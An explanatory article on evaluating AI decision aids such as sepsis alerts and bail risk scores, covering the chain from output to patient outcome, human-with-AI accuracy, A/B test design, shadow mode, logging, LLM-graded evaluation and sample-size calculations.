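# A/B Testing and Continuous Monitoring of AI Decision Aids in Use

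## What is an AI decision aid, and how can one tell whether it helps?

An AI decision aid is software that gives a prediction, warning or recommendation to a person who makes the final decision. In hospitals, such software warns staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Some American courts give judges a risk score at bail hearings. Banks use software to flag suspicious payments for fraud analysts to review, and online exam services use it to flag candidates whose behaviour a proctor should check.

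An AI decision aid leaves the decision to a person, whereas the output of fully automated software takes effect without anyone's approval. Bank software that blocks cards by itself is fully automated, but software that puts the payment in an analyst's queue with a score attached is a decision aid. The distinction is less clear if the analyst approves every suggestion within seconds, because the analyst is then hardly deciding anything. In a bail trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, the judge clearly made the decisions. The Public Safety Assessment, a formula that uses a defendant's age and criminal history to score the risk of a missed court date or a new crime, led to a recommendation of either cash bail or release without a deposit. According to figures in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), the judge, after seeing the recommendation, decided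 against it in about a quarter of cases.

In that courtroom, the judge gets the advice, but the decision affects the defendant. The same is true of most of the examples above, and Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, point to it as a basic difference from a drug trial. A drug acts directly on the patient who takes it, while a warning can affect the patient only through what the doctor does next. A trial may therefore find no benefit from good advice because the tool delivered it in an unhelpful way.

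### From output to outcome

Suppose a hospital installs a sepsis warning system, and 100 patients on its wards develop sepsis over the following months.

1. **Output.** The software flags 80 of the 100 and misses the rest.
2. **Display.** The warning appears in the patient's electronic record. For 20 of the 80, nobody has the record open until a doctor is already at the bedside, which leaves 60 warnings on a screen in time.
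3. **Reading.** Staff read 45 of the 60. The others get lost among the dozens of alerts that the same screen produces every shift.
4. **Decision.** Doctors change the treatment of 18 patients. In the other 27 cases they had already ordered antibiotics, or they read the warning and disagreed.
5. **Outcome.** Six of the 18 do better than they otherwise would have. The remaining 12 would have recovered anyway, or were too ill for the earlier treatment to matter.

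The software found 80% of the cases and helped 6% of the patients. If the hospital bought a better model that found 90% of the cases and changed nothing else, it could expect to help fewer than 7%. If it kept the old model and got staff to read every warning, it could expect to help 8%. The software will also have raised false alarms for patients without sepsis, which take time to read and sometimes lead to needless antibiotics. Real hospitals have had similar losses at the reading step. According to *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, an earlier automated warning score for hospital wards did not reduce deaths or transfers to intensive care because it produced too many alerts.

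Health informatics researchers call this sequence the information value chain. In *Assessing Technology Success and Failure Using Information Value Chain Theory*, Coiera (2019) warns that a good result at one step may not carry over to the next. He describes a real feedback system for heart rehabilitation teams. Out of 1,000 readings of quality indicators, 614 showed poor performance. The teams picked 379 of these for action and followed through on 31, and patients' outcomes did not change. Coiera concludes that a better tool would not have helped, because the teams could not turn their decisions into changes in care.

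Some of an aid's benefit can be lost even before it produces its output. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 British adults invented medical scenarios and randomly assigned them to use one of three chatbots or whatever source they would normally use at home. When the models were given the full scenario directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. In conversation with participants, they named one in only 66% to 73%, partly because people left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message contained only part of the necessary information. The participants' own final answers included a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and people without a chatbot did better. A test of the models alone would have missed these losses, although the models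 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) date from 2024 and newer ones may lose less.

### Comparing with and without the aid

We can count the six patients only because the hospital is invented. Nobody could do so in a real hospital, because no record shows what would have happened to the same patient without the warning. Evaluators have to use other patients or other decisions for comparison, and the choice of comparison matters a great deal.

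The simplest way to tell whether an aid helps is to compare the same people's decisions before and after they see its advice. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026), nine primary care doctors wrote treatment plans for 200 written cases, then saw an AI recommendation and could revise their plans. The share of plans that followed medical guidelines rose from 50.5% to 70.0%. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who revised their plans without the AI, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the gain may come from the extra time to think.

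Comparing people who used the advice with people who ignored it can also mislead, because the two groups may differ in other ways. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes a large study of a sepsis alert in which hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on the alert within three hours. But the clinicians decided which alerts to act on quickly. They may have moved fastest for patients with the clearest signs, or on quiet shifts with enough nurses, and those patients might have done better even without an alert.

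An A/B test removes this problem by randomly assigning users or cases in a live system to two or more versions and comparing the results. One version can be the old way of working without the aid, and the people or cases that get it form the control group. Random assignment tends to spread everything else evenly over the groups, including the severity of illness, the diligence of the doctors and factors that nobody thought to record. Any difference in the results then comes from the aid or from chance.

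The measured difference between two groups depends partly on luck. The systematic review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* includes a randomised trial of a sepsis alert in a Thai hospital. Of 256 patients in the alert group, 68.4% received antibiotics within an hour, against 60.1% of 318 patients in the control group. The difference is 8.3 percentage points, but a different sample of patients would have given a somewhat different number. Researchers usually express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true difference in 95 out of 100 repetitions of the trial. The textbook formula for two percentages gives a range of about 0.5 to 16 points, so the alert might have made almost no difference or a large one. Even that range is probably too narrow, because the formula treats each patient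 as a separate draw and the trial randomised patients in groups.

The review also gives a P value of 0.04, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the alert had no effect. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the P value is below 0.05, which corresponds to a 95% interval that excludes zero. A statistically significant result is not necessarily important. In the same trial, the median time from arrival at triage to antibiotics fell from 50 minutes to 46, and a doctor might reasonably doubt that four minutes matter much.

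A non-significant result does not prove that an aid has no effect, since the test may have been too small to detect one. As a rule of thumb, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many cases. Small tests can detect large effects. For example, *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial with only 34 medical students per group, in which students with a language model found the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time and those without one 32.4%.

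### The person, the AI and the two together

That student trial compared people with and without the aid. Developers more often publish the accuracy of the AI alone, which is easily mistaken for the accuracy people will reach with it. The two can differ widely, as in an experiment discussed in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). It had two tasks, spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds in photographs. In both, participants came from the same pool and used the same interface with an equally accurate AI. The table compares their results with those of a sepsis experiment described below.

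| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Bird photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Treatment of complex sepsis | 47.1% | 31.8% | 56.3% |

A little algebra explains the first two rows. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy. Let *r* be the share of cases with correct advice in which the person ends up right, and *s* the share of cases with wrong advice in which the person ends up right anyway. Then

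accuracy of person with AI = *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *s*

Testing the AI alone measures only *a*, not *r* or *s*. With the birds, participants must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's mistakes to reach 90% accuracy, even if they accepted every correct suggestion (*r* = 1). With the hotel reviews, participants fell below the AI because they were wrong despite correct advice in at least 4% of all cases. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the software.

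The design of the aid can also change *r* and *s*. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), participants worked with AIs that were all 66% accurate but differed in how likely they were to state more confidence in a right answer than in a wrong one. For every 10-point increase in that likelihood, the joint result improved by about 2 percentage points relative to the better of the person and the AI.

The sepsis row comes from Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. They first ran their model on the records of 6,928 patients, where its recommendations looked better overall than the treating doctors' decisions. They then gave 228 critical care doctors complex written cases, for which a panel of experts had rated the possible treatments. Doctors who saw the AI's recommendation made an optimal choice 56.3% of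 the time. Always following the AI would have produced an optimal choice only 31.8% of the time, worse than doctors did without it. When the advice was poor, many doctors chose a treatment close to the recommended one but better. Doctors who saw the recommendations did better than those who didn't, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not establish that the tool helps.

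In the Dane County trial, the judge saw the score's recommendation in a randomly chosen set of hearings. Seeing it raised the judge's agreement with it by 5.6 points but did not change the rate of wrong decisions. Following the score alone would have produced worse decisions than the judge's, mainly because it recommended cash bail for people who would have committed no crime if released. Agreement, or the acceptance rate, can therefore rise without any improvement in accuracy.

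*Evidence-Grounded AI for Musculoskeletal Care* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an orthopaedic AI system that outperformed experienced specialists in a comparison with 81 doctors. In a separate study of 1,870 complex cases, doctors managed 27.2% successfully through the whole chain of decisions when they had the system, up from 16.6% without it. This is a substantial gain, but nearly three quarters of the cases still fell short of full success.

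In a 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled the results of 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that compared people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. To put different tasks on one scale, they used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual results typically vary. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). Where people beat the AI, the combination did better than either alone (0.46). Where the AI beat people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (−0.54). In tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, the combination showed a small gain (0.19), but the interval included zero (−0.09 to 0.48).

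These experiments mostly predate current language models, and according to *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, the overall loss disappeared when the analysis covered only studies from 2022 and 2023. The loss reappeared in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which used AI agents to search for, read and code studies of generative AI. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (0.53). Only 171 of those results included a test of the AI by itself, and in those, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35.

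The gain over people alone is probably somewhat overstated, because smaller experiments reported larger gains. The shortfall against the better performer is based on 54 experiments and shrank to 0.20 without the outliers. The human checks on the agents' work were small. The analysis also leaves out rule-based aids and simple predictive models, which many hospitals and courts still use.

The right baseline depends on the alternatives. Where the law requires a judge to decide, evaluators should compare judges' decisions with and without the score. A bank that could let the software act alone should also check whether adding an analyst improves on the software's decisions. The 2024 result suggests that adding a person will help less often as AI overtakes people on more tasks.

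### Validation, A/B tests and monitoring

A one-off validation runs the tool on cases with known answers and measures the accuracy of the AI alone. It is inexpensive and can stop a bad tool before anybody relies on it. Validation came late for the Epic Sepsis Model, an alert that was already widely used in American hospitals when independent validation found that it caught 33% of sepsis cases and that only 12% of its alarms were correct. A good validation result only justifies further evaluation. Kshatri (2026) argues in *From AUC to Action* that hospitals should judge sepsis alerts by whether care changes safely, for example through faster antibiotics without more overtreatment, and not only by the AUC, the chance that the software ranks a patient with sepsis above one without.

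An A/B test measures how an AI decision aid changes care in one place over one period. Without validation first, the test would expose half the patients to a tool that might be useless or harmful, and it would be a slow and expensive way to find that out.

Continuous monitoring means measuring the tool for as long as people use it. Rao, Keller and colleagues explain in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings that cannot reproduce real use. Monitoring is used to check whether the tool still works as expected and to detect drift (a change over time in the cases or their outcomes). It can also reveal unforeseen side effects. Monitoring methods are still immature.

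Monitoring needs the accuracy measured in earlier tests as a baseline for detecting a drop. It is also hard to identify the cause of a change from monitoring alone. If patients start getting antibiotics later than usual in January, the alert may be failing, or the hospital may be short of nurses during a flu wave. The hospital can distinguish these explanations by keeping a holdback, a small random group that stays without the tool after launch, because a flu wave would slow treatment with or without the tool.

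## What does the system have to record?

A hospital can compare its holdback with its other patients only if the software records the same information about both groups. The software has to record most of it at the time, because nobody can reconstruct months later what was on a doctor's screen. The record needs one row for every case in which the AI decision aid could have given advice, including those in which it gave none.

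### One row for each case

| Field | What to store | What nobody can measure without it |
|---|---|---|
| Case | An identifier and the time, for every eligible case | How many cases the aid missed |
| Assigned version | The version that the random draw gave this case, even if the user ended up seeing another | The effect of the aid, because the analyst cannot rebuild the groups of the A/B test |
| Model, prompt and threshold version | The exact version of each | Whether an update caused a change in the results |
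| Inputs | The data as they stood when the software ran | Why an output was wrong, and what another version would have advised |
| Output | The score and full text, even when no warning followed | Accuracy, and the effect of a different threshold |
| Display | Whether and when the advice appeared on screen | Whether users rejected the advice or never had it in front of them |
| Response | Opened, accepted, overridden, deferred or ignored, with the time and any stated reason | The acceptance rate, and why users disagree |
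| Final decision | What the person did in the end, taken from the order, ruling or case file | Whether the aid changed any decisions |
| Outcome | What happened later and when it became known, or why it is missing | Whether the changed decisions helped anyone |

The prompt needs a version number because in a tool built on a language model, the wording of the prompt can set the threshold for a warning. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, uses a decision aid called AI Consult, whose language model reviews the clinician's notes during a visit and returns a green, yellow or red rating. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that Penda controls the number of red warnings mainly through the explanations and examples in the prompt. Staff loosened the prompt after tests in which gaps in the patient's history set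 off too many warnings. An analyst who knew only the name of the model could mistake the effect of such an edit for a change in the patients.

A case from a children's hospital in Toronto shows why the system has to record a model's inputs as well as its scores. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested a model that predicts from ultrasound images which infants with a swollen kidney will need surgery. Its AUC was 0.90 on images from the original collection but 0.50 on new patients, which is no better than chance, and it classed every new kidney as obstructed. The team first suspected a difference in the patients, who were younger than the original group, but adding age and the side of the kidney to the model hardly helped. The main cause was the file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and when the researchers saved the new images as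 JPEGs, the AUC on the same patients rose to about 0.85. They could not have run this check if they had kept only the model's scores.

Campanella, Croken and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, describe software that keeps such a record for AI models in pathology, and three institutions have used it. The software gives every run of a model on a slide its own identifier and stores the slide, the model version, the score, the timing and any error under it. Staff can attach later test results to the same identifier. If a run fails, the software still writes a row marked as failed, because otherwise a crash would look the same as a slide on which the model found nothing. The software also computes a short code from the slide's identifier, its storage location and the model version, and skips any slide whose code already exists so no slide counts twice. The code would not reveal a converted or replaced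 image, because it does not depend on the file's contents.

To record the user's response, hospitals can start from *StructureDefinition CDSHooksFeedback*, a specification from the health data standards body HL7. It has fields for the advice the user acted on, the time, and a coded reason or comment. It has only two outcomes, accepted and overridden, so a hospital that also wants to track deferred warnings or warnings that nobody opened has to add its own fields.

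### The funnel

Suppose a hospital's record for one quarter contains these numbers:

| Step | Cases | Share of previous step | Share of eligible cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible | 10,000 | | 100% |
| Software produced a warning | 1,200 | 12% | 12% |
| Warning appeared on screen | 1,000 | 83% | 10% |
| User opened it | 700 | 70% | 7% |
| User accepted it | 350 | 50% | 3.5% |

The 12% depends on the threshold and on how ill the patients are. If it jumps to 20% overnight, someone has probably changed the software or the data feeding it. The 200 warnings never appeared because of a technical problem, such as a reply that arrived after the doctor had closed the record, so training staff will not fix it. The 70% reflects how much attention users pay to the warnings, and the 50% reflects what they think of the advice after reading it.

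The acceptance rate is 35% of displayed recommendations. A vendor could truthfully report 50% by counting only opened warnings, so any rate should be published with its denominator. A funnel should also count cases, since several warnings about one patient can inflate every row.

Clicks are a poor substitute for the final decision. Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, followed 1,243 alerts about patients with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure during a randomised trial in 15 primary care clinics. Doctors overrode 59.6% of the alerts and deferred 14.6%. Every alert included a pre-ticked blood test order. Doctors accepted the order in 28.2% of alerts, which put it in a basket, but they signed only 32.5% of those orders. So about 9% of alerts led directly to a signed test order, a third of the acceptance rate.

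The alert nevertheless seems to have changed what doctors did. Doctors who saw it signed orders in line with the recommendation 49.9% of the time, compared with 34.6% for those who did not, and many of them must have done so outside the alert window. An analyst who looked only at clicks in the window would have missed those orders. The control group had no clicks, so the final decision is the only field that both groups share. Even that field contains errors, including four cases in which a doctor appears to have signed a prescription by mistake. One came to light when the patient asked about a drug they had never taken.

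### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the software runs on live cases and records its output without showing it to the user. Hospitals mostly use it before launch. The Toronto team found its file problem this way, before the model could affect any child's care. Shadow mode also exposes faults unrelated to accuracy. For these, Campanella and colleagues list the share of eligible cases the software picks up, the failure rate and the time to a result.

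*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 shadow-mode evaluations. Most reported technical scores such as the AUC, and far fewer checked the outputs against what turned out to be true of the patients on site. Shadow mode cannot show how people will respond to the advice, because nobody sees it.

After launch, shadow mode is useful for recording what the tool would have shown the control group. In Penda's 2025 rollout, AI Consult reviewed every clinician's notes but showed its ratings to only half of the clinicians. Penda tracked how often the last review of a visit was still red, which in the first weeks was 35% to 40% of visits in both groups. Without the shadow record, Penda might have credited the tool with every red rating that cleared, although about as many cleared for clinicians who never saw the ratings.

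### Comparing only the cases with a warning

The shadow record also allows a much more sensitive comparison. Suppose an aid gives a warning in 5% of cases, and the warning cuts the share of wrong decisions in those cases from 50% to 40%. Users see nothing in the other 95% of cases, so their decisions there don't change. The effect across all cases is therefore 5% of 10 percentage points, or half a percentage point.

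By a common rule of thumb, a test has an 80% chance of detecting an effect if it has about this many cases:

cases per group = 16 × variance ÷ effect²

For a yes-or-no result, the variance is the share of "yes" times the share of "no", which is about 0.25 when both are near one half. If that holds for all cases as well as for those with a warning, the two analyses need:

- **All cases:** 16 × 0.25 ÷ 0.005² = 160,000 eligible cases per group.
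- **Only cases with a warning:** 16 × 0.25 ÷ 0.10² = 400 cases with a warning per group. At a rate of 5%, a hospital collects these from 8,000 eligible cases.

The saving is a factor of 20, one divided by the 5% warning rate. *Zero to Hero* (Deng, Kanai and colleagues, 2021), a paper on online experiments, gives the same figure for the drop in sampling variance. The saving would be about a factor of eight in the funnel above, where warnings appear in 12% of cases.

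The saving is smaller when outcomes vary more among cases with a warning, as they often do in medicine. If 2% of all patients die but 20% of those with a warning do, the variance is 0.02 for all patients and 0.16 for those with a warning, and the saving falls from a factor of 20 to about 2.5. On websites, outcomes tend to vary less among the users who could be affected by a change. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) argues that users who meet the condition for seeing a new feature are usually more alike than users in general.

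The comparison is fair only if the version a case gets does not affect whether it triggers, a condition that *Network experimentation at scale* (2020) states formally. Learning can break this condition. In Penda's rollout, the share of visits whose first review came back red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, and stayed at 45% to 50% among the others. Comparing only the red visits would leave out those in which a clinician had already learned to avoid the mistake. To check for this, an analyst can count the warnings in each group. If the random draw split cases evenly, the counts should be about the same, and if they aren't, comparing all cases is safer.

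The method also assumes that an aid has no effect when it gives no warning. Penda's clinicians kept waiting in case a warning was about to appear, so Penda added a green tick for notes without problems. The tick is also advice, because it can reassure a clinician who should have looked again.

If nobody ran the aid in shadow mode for the control group, an analyst who has the stored inputs can run the same version on those inputs afterwards. This is impossible when the trigger is a choice by the user, such as opting in to a new feature. In that case, Deng and colleagues use the people in the treatment group who never triggered. The feature cannot have affected them, so any difference between them and comparable controls is due to chance, and the analyst can subtract a suitable part of it from the overall result. They make the controls comparable by weighting each one by the estimated probability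 that he or she would not have triggered. In one real experiment, this method cut the variance by a factor of 60.

### Measuring relevance

Advice is relevant if it bears on the decision at hand, arrives before the user decides, and recommends something local staff can do. The most direct way to measure this is to have experts rate a random sample of the advice.

Penda reviewed the first version of AI Consult, introduced in February 2024, which gave feedback only when a clinician clicked a button. Its quality team drew 100 cases at random and read the notes written before the advice, the advice and the final notes. A rating of 5 meant that the advice was relevant, comprehensive, locally appropriate and actionable, and a rating of 1 meant that it was harmful. The team gave 64 outputs a 5, 21 a 4 and 14 a 3, and could not assess one case because the notes lacked detail. It found no unsafe output,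 but a sample of 99 cannot rule out an unsafe rate of up to about 3%. The reviewers also worked for the organisation that had built the tool, and they could only rate advice that a clinician had asked for.

Despite its good ratings, clinicians used this version in only about 60% of visits, and the reviewers saw many cases in which clinicians did not follow correct and actionable feedback.

For the second version, which runs without a click, Penda first tried calling the model only when the patient moved on to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take it back. Penda now calls the model whenever a clinician leaves an important field in the record, such as the diagnosis. In testing, however, clicking away a red warning also counted as leaving a field and could set off the next warning.

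In live use, replies became much slower because many clinicians were calling the model at once. Penda noticed this only when its staff sat in with clinicians at every clinic, and it rewrote the software until replies took under three seconds on average. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had left to collect the medicine, so Penda had to coach them to write during the visit.

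Recording when the advice appears and when the user decides makes such delays visible. If 250 of the 1,000 displayed warnings in the funnel came after the decision, at most 750 could have influenced a decision. Advice can also come too early. The kidney disease alert appeared as soon as a doctor opened the patient's record, and one doctor overrode it with the comment "Never met him yet. This field is too early".

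Such comments show the value of asking for reasons. Other doctors wrote that the patient had once reacted badly to the recommended drug, or that a specialist was in charge. But reasons are useful only if users take care in giving them. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, examined 4.2 million overrides at two Saudi hospitals. The most common menu choice, at 43%, was "physician approved override", which doesn't explain why the doctor overrode the alert. For another 37.7%, the doctor chose "no overridden reason selected". Of the 13,461 comments doctors typed, 68% were meaningless, such as "Gjgfh".

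Two pharmacists then checked 307 of the overrides against the patients' records and judged 79.5% of them appropriate, but only 16 of the 37 overrides of new drug allergy alerts. They could not have found this difference from the reason codes alone. The overall percentage is a rough guide at best, because the sample had about the same number of alerts of each common type, whereas duplicate drug warnings made up 80% of alerts in practice.

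The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an American group of health organisations and technology companies, lists metrics for decision aids in its *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* and marks each for use before launch, after launch or both. Before launch, CHAI suggests that at least 90% of the advice should agree with specialty guidelines and that every citation should be verifiable. After launch, it recommends tracking how long users take to complete a task and the share of outputs they override for safety reasons. Response time and performance in different patient groups apply to both stages. Calculating these metrics requires an event record, with reason codes for safety overrides and timestamps for task times. Most of the metrics have no fixed benchmark, and none measures whether advice arrived before the decision or whether patients did better.

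### Late and missing outcomes

Outcomes often arrive long after the decision, so the record should distinguish "not yet known" from "nothing happened". A hospital that compares deaths among this week's patients with deaths among last month's will see an apparent improvement because it has followed this week's patients for less time. The usual remedy is a fixed follow-up window. If the outcome is survival after 30 days, the analysis covers only cases that are at least 30 days old.

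*AI as an intervention* recommends that teams that cannot wait for the outcome they care about measure an earlier one that correlates with it. In sepsis, that might be the time to antibiotics. The early measure may improve without patients doing any better.

Some outcomes are missing because patients can't be reached. Penda phones patients eight days after a visit, and in its rollout it reached fewer than 39% of them. The share was almost identical in both groups, which is reassuring, but the patients who answered may still differ from those who did not, and the researchers treated these results as exploratory. Other outcomes are missing because of the decision itself. For example, a court cannot learn whether a defendant it kept in jail would have returned for trial. This problem, known as selective labels, needs its own methods.

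### Expert review and grading by language models

Where no outcome exists, experts can judge the advice or the decision, but they need to see cases without a warning as well as cases with one. Suppose experts at the hospital in the funnel review 200 of the 1,200 cases with a warning and 200 of the 8,800 without. They find that 120 of the warnings were right and that the aid should have given a warning in 10 of the other cases. Scaled up to all 10,000 cases, this means 720 correct warnings and 440 missed cases, so the aid caught about 62% of the cases that needed a warning. An analyst who forgot to scale up would report 120 out of 130, or 92%. The 62% is a rough estimate, because finding 10 missed cases in a sample of 200 is consistent with about 240 to 790 missed cases overall.

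Expert time is expensive, so many teams let a language model do the grading. Its raw scores are biased. Suppose it passes 90% of good outputs and correctly fails 70% of bad ones. If 60 out of 100 outputs are good, it passes 54 of these and 12 of the 40 bad ones, and reports 66%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct this with a formula from epidemiology:

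true share = (raw share + *b* − 1) ÷ (*g* + *b* − 1)

Here *g* is the share of good outputs that the model passes and *b* the share of bad outputs that it fails. In the example, (0.66 + 0.7 − 1) ÷ 0.6 gives 60%. Estimating *g* and *b* requires cases that people have also graded. With a grader like this one and a raw score of 30%, the researchers needed about 200 such cases to get a confidence interval narrower than 10 points, even with unlimited grading by the model. An alternative in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) is to subtract the model's average error in the human-graded sample from its raw score.

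Comparing two versions of an aid is riskier. Suppose 60% of the old version's outputs are good and 65% of the new version's are, but the grader passes only 80% of the new version's good outputs because they are terser. The new version's raw score is then 62.5%. If the analyst corrects it using the grader's error rates on the old version, the result is 54%, and the better version looks six points worse. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data on biology questions, where the grader was far better at judging one model's answers than the other's. Experts should therefore grade a sample from each version.

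Model graders may also be too lenient. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four model graders were each more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians on the same 50 items. Clinicians also disagree with each other, so *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) recommends reporting the agreement between experts before comparing a model with them. It also recommends regularly testing the grader on a fixed set of cases with known answers, and raising an alarm if its performance moves more than 5% from the baseline. The event record should also include the grader's version, because an update to the grader can look like a change in the aid.

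### Privacy

A full record of inputs and outcomes is also a detailed file on patients or defendants, and on the staff who treated or judged them. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) points out that sending it to an outside company's model for grading may be too risky. A hospital can run the grader on its own computers, or remove names and other identifiers before sending the record out. Penda trains its clinicians to keep identifiers out of their notes. Its data team checked the notes for the rollout study, found possible identifiers in about 5 out of every 10,000, and blacked them out. The researchers did not receive patients' or clinicians' names.

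Permanently removing every identifier makes it impossible to match later outcomes to the right records. A practical compromise is to replace each name with a random code and let the hospital keep the list linking codes to names, which the analysts cannot see.

Deciding how long to keep the logs also involves a trade-off. The EU AI Act's *Article 12* will require AI systems classed as high-risk to log events automatically from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* summary, organisations that use these systems must keep the logs for at least six months. The kidney disease trial measured its main outcome, blood pressure, after 180 days, so a hospital that deleted its logs after six months could lose them just as the first results came in.

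## How is an A/B test run on a live decision aid?

With these records in place, a team can test two versions of an AI decision aid on real cases. Suppose a group of clinics has an aid that advises doctors whether a patient with a cough needs an antibiotic. Doctors often override it, and the team that runs it suspects that doctors would follow its advice more often if it gave a reason.

### Question and versions

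The team first needs a question that specifies the change to test and the result to measure, such as "Does showing a one-sentence reason reduce antibiotic prescriptions for coughs?" "Is the new version better?" is too vague, because a doctor may want quicker visits while a manager wants a smaller drug bill.

The two versions should differ only in the reason. If the team also moved the advice to the top of the screen, it could not tell which change had made the difference. Sometimes a team wants to test a whole package. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a randomised test with 598 sepsis patients, in which the hospital combined a warning flag in the record with an automatic message to a pharmacist. Patients who had both got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours under standard care. The result supports the package,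 but it doesn't show whether the flag alone would help in a hospital without a pharmacist on duty.

### The unit of randomisation

Next, the team decides what to assign at random.

| Unit | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Case | Every user works with both versions, so differences between users largely cancel out | Users carry habits from one version to the other |
| Decision-maker | Each user learns only one version | There are far fewer users than cases, and they differ from each other |
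| Team or site | Colleagues who work together share a version | There are fewer sites still, and one unusual site can distort the result |

The Dane County bail trial had to randomise cases because a single judge made the decisions. Randomising cases can cause contamination, in which a user carries habits learned with the tool into cases without it. If Penda had switched AI Consult on and off from visit to visit, the habits clinicians learned from its red warnings would have improved the control visits too, making the tool look less useful than it was.

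Contamination can also exaggerate a benefit. Doctors who are used to warnings may take the absence of one as a sign that all is well, and in control cases the aid never shows a warning. A notice that the aid is off for that patient reduces this risk.

Randomising doctors stops habits formed with one version of the aid from carrying over to the other, but it can be hard to set up. Austrian, Mendoza and colleagues (2021) report in *Applying A/B Testing to Clinical Decision Support* that the records software at NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York, could randomise patients automatically, but that their team would have had to assign thousands of clinicians by hand.

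Some changes only make sense for a whole site. *Data‐Driven Implementation Trials* (Xie, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in 30 children's clinics where staff were meant to advise parents on storing guns safely and give them a free lock. Every clinic got a template in the patient's record that prompted the conversation. Some clinics, chosen at random, also got a facilitator who worked with the whole clinic. Parents received both the advice and a lock in 49% of visits at the clinics with a facilitator and 22% at the others.

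### Metrics

Before the test starts, the team should choose one main metric that will answer the question. If it tests 20 metrics and there is no real effect, it should expect about one to reach statistical significance by chance. The clinics could use the share of cough patients who leave with an antibiotic prescription. This metric comes from the prescription record, so it means the same thing in both groups.

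A guardrail metric is a measure of possible harm, fixed in advance, that can stop a test regardless of the main result. An aid that discourages antibiotics might also discourage them for patients with pneumonia, so the clinics could track hospital admissions within 14 days. Admissions are rare, so a few more in one group may be chance. The team could also track a more common early sign, such as patients who return within a week because they feel worse. It should write down beforehand how large a rise would stop the test, since people who like the new version will be tempted to dismiss a rise.

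### Sample size and the design effect

The sample size depends on the smallest effect worth finding. Suppose 40% of cough patients now get an antibiotic and the team wants to detect a drop to 35%. The variance is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and the rule of thumb given earlier (16 × variance ÷ effect²) gives 16 × 0.24 ÷ 0.05² = 1,536 patients per group. If 100 doctors each see 90 cough patients during the test, the team has 9,000 patients, almost three times the 3,072 it needs.

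That calculation works if the team randomises patients. If it randomises doctors, it has to allow for the fact that some doctors prescribe freely and others rarely, so two patients of the same doctor are more likely to get the same treatment than two patients of different doctors. A doctor's ninetieth patient therefore adds less new information than the first. Statisticians measure this similarity with the intracluster correlation ρ (the Greek letter rho), the share of all variation in the outcome that lies between doctors. The design effect is the factor by which it inflates the required sample:

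design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of patients per doctor. With *m* = 90 and ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 89 × 0.05 = 5.45. The 9,000 patients therefore provide as much information as about 1,650 independent patients (9,000 ÷ 5.45), or about 825 per group, roughly half of what the team needs.

Running the test for longer would hardly help, because however many patients each doctor sees, the effective number of patients cannot exceed the number of doctors divided by ρ, which is 100 ÷ 0.05 = 2,000. Recruiting more doctors would help more, and about 186 with 90 patients each would be enough. The clinics could also adjust the analysis for each doctor's pre-test prescribing rate. If these rates explain half of the variation between doctors, the effective number rises from 1,650 to about 2,800.

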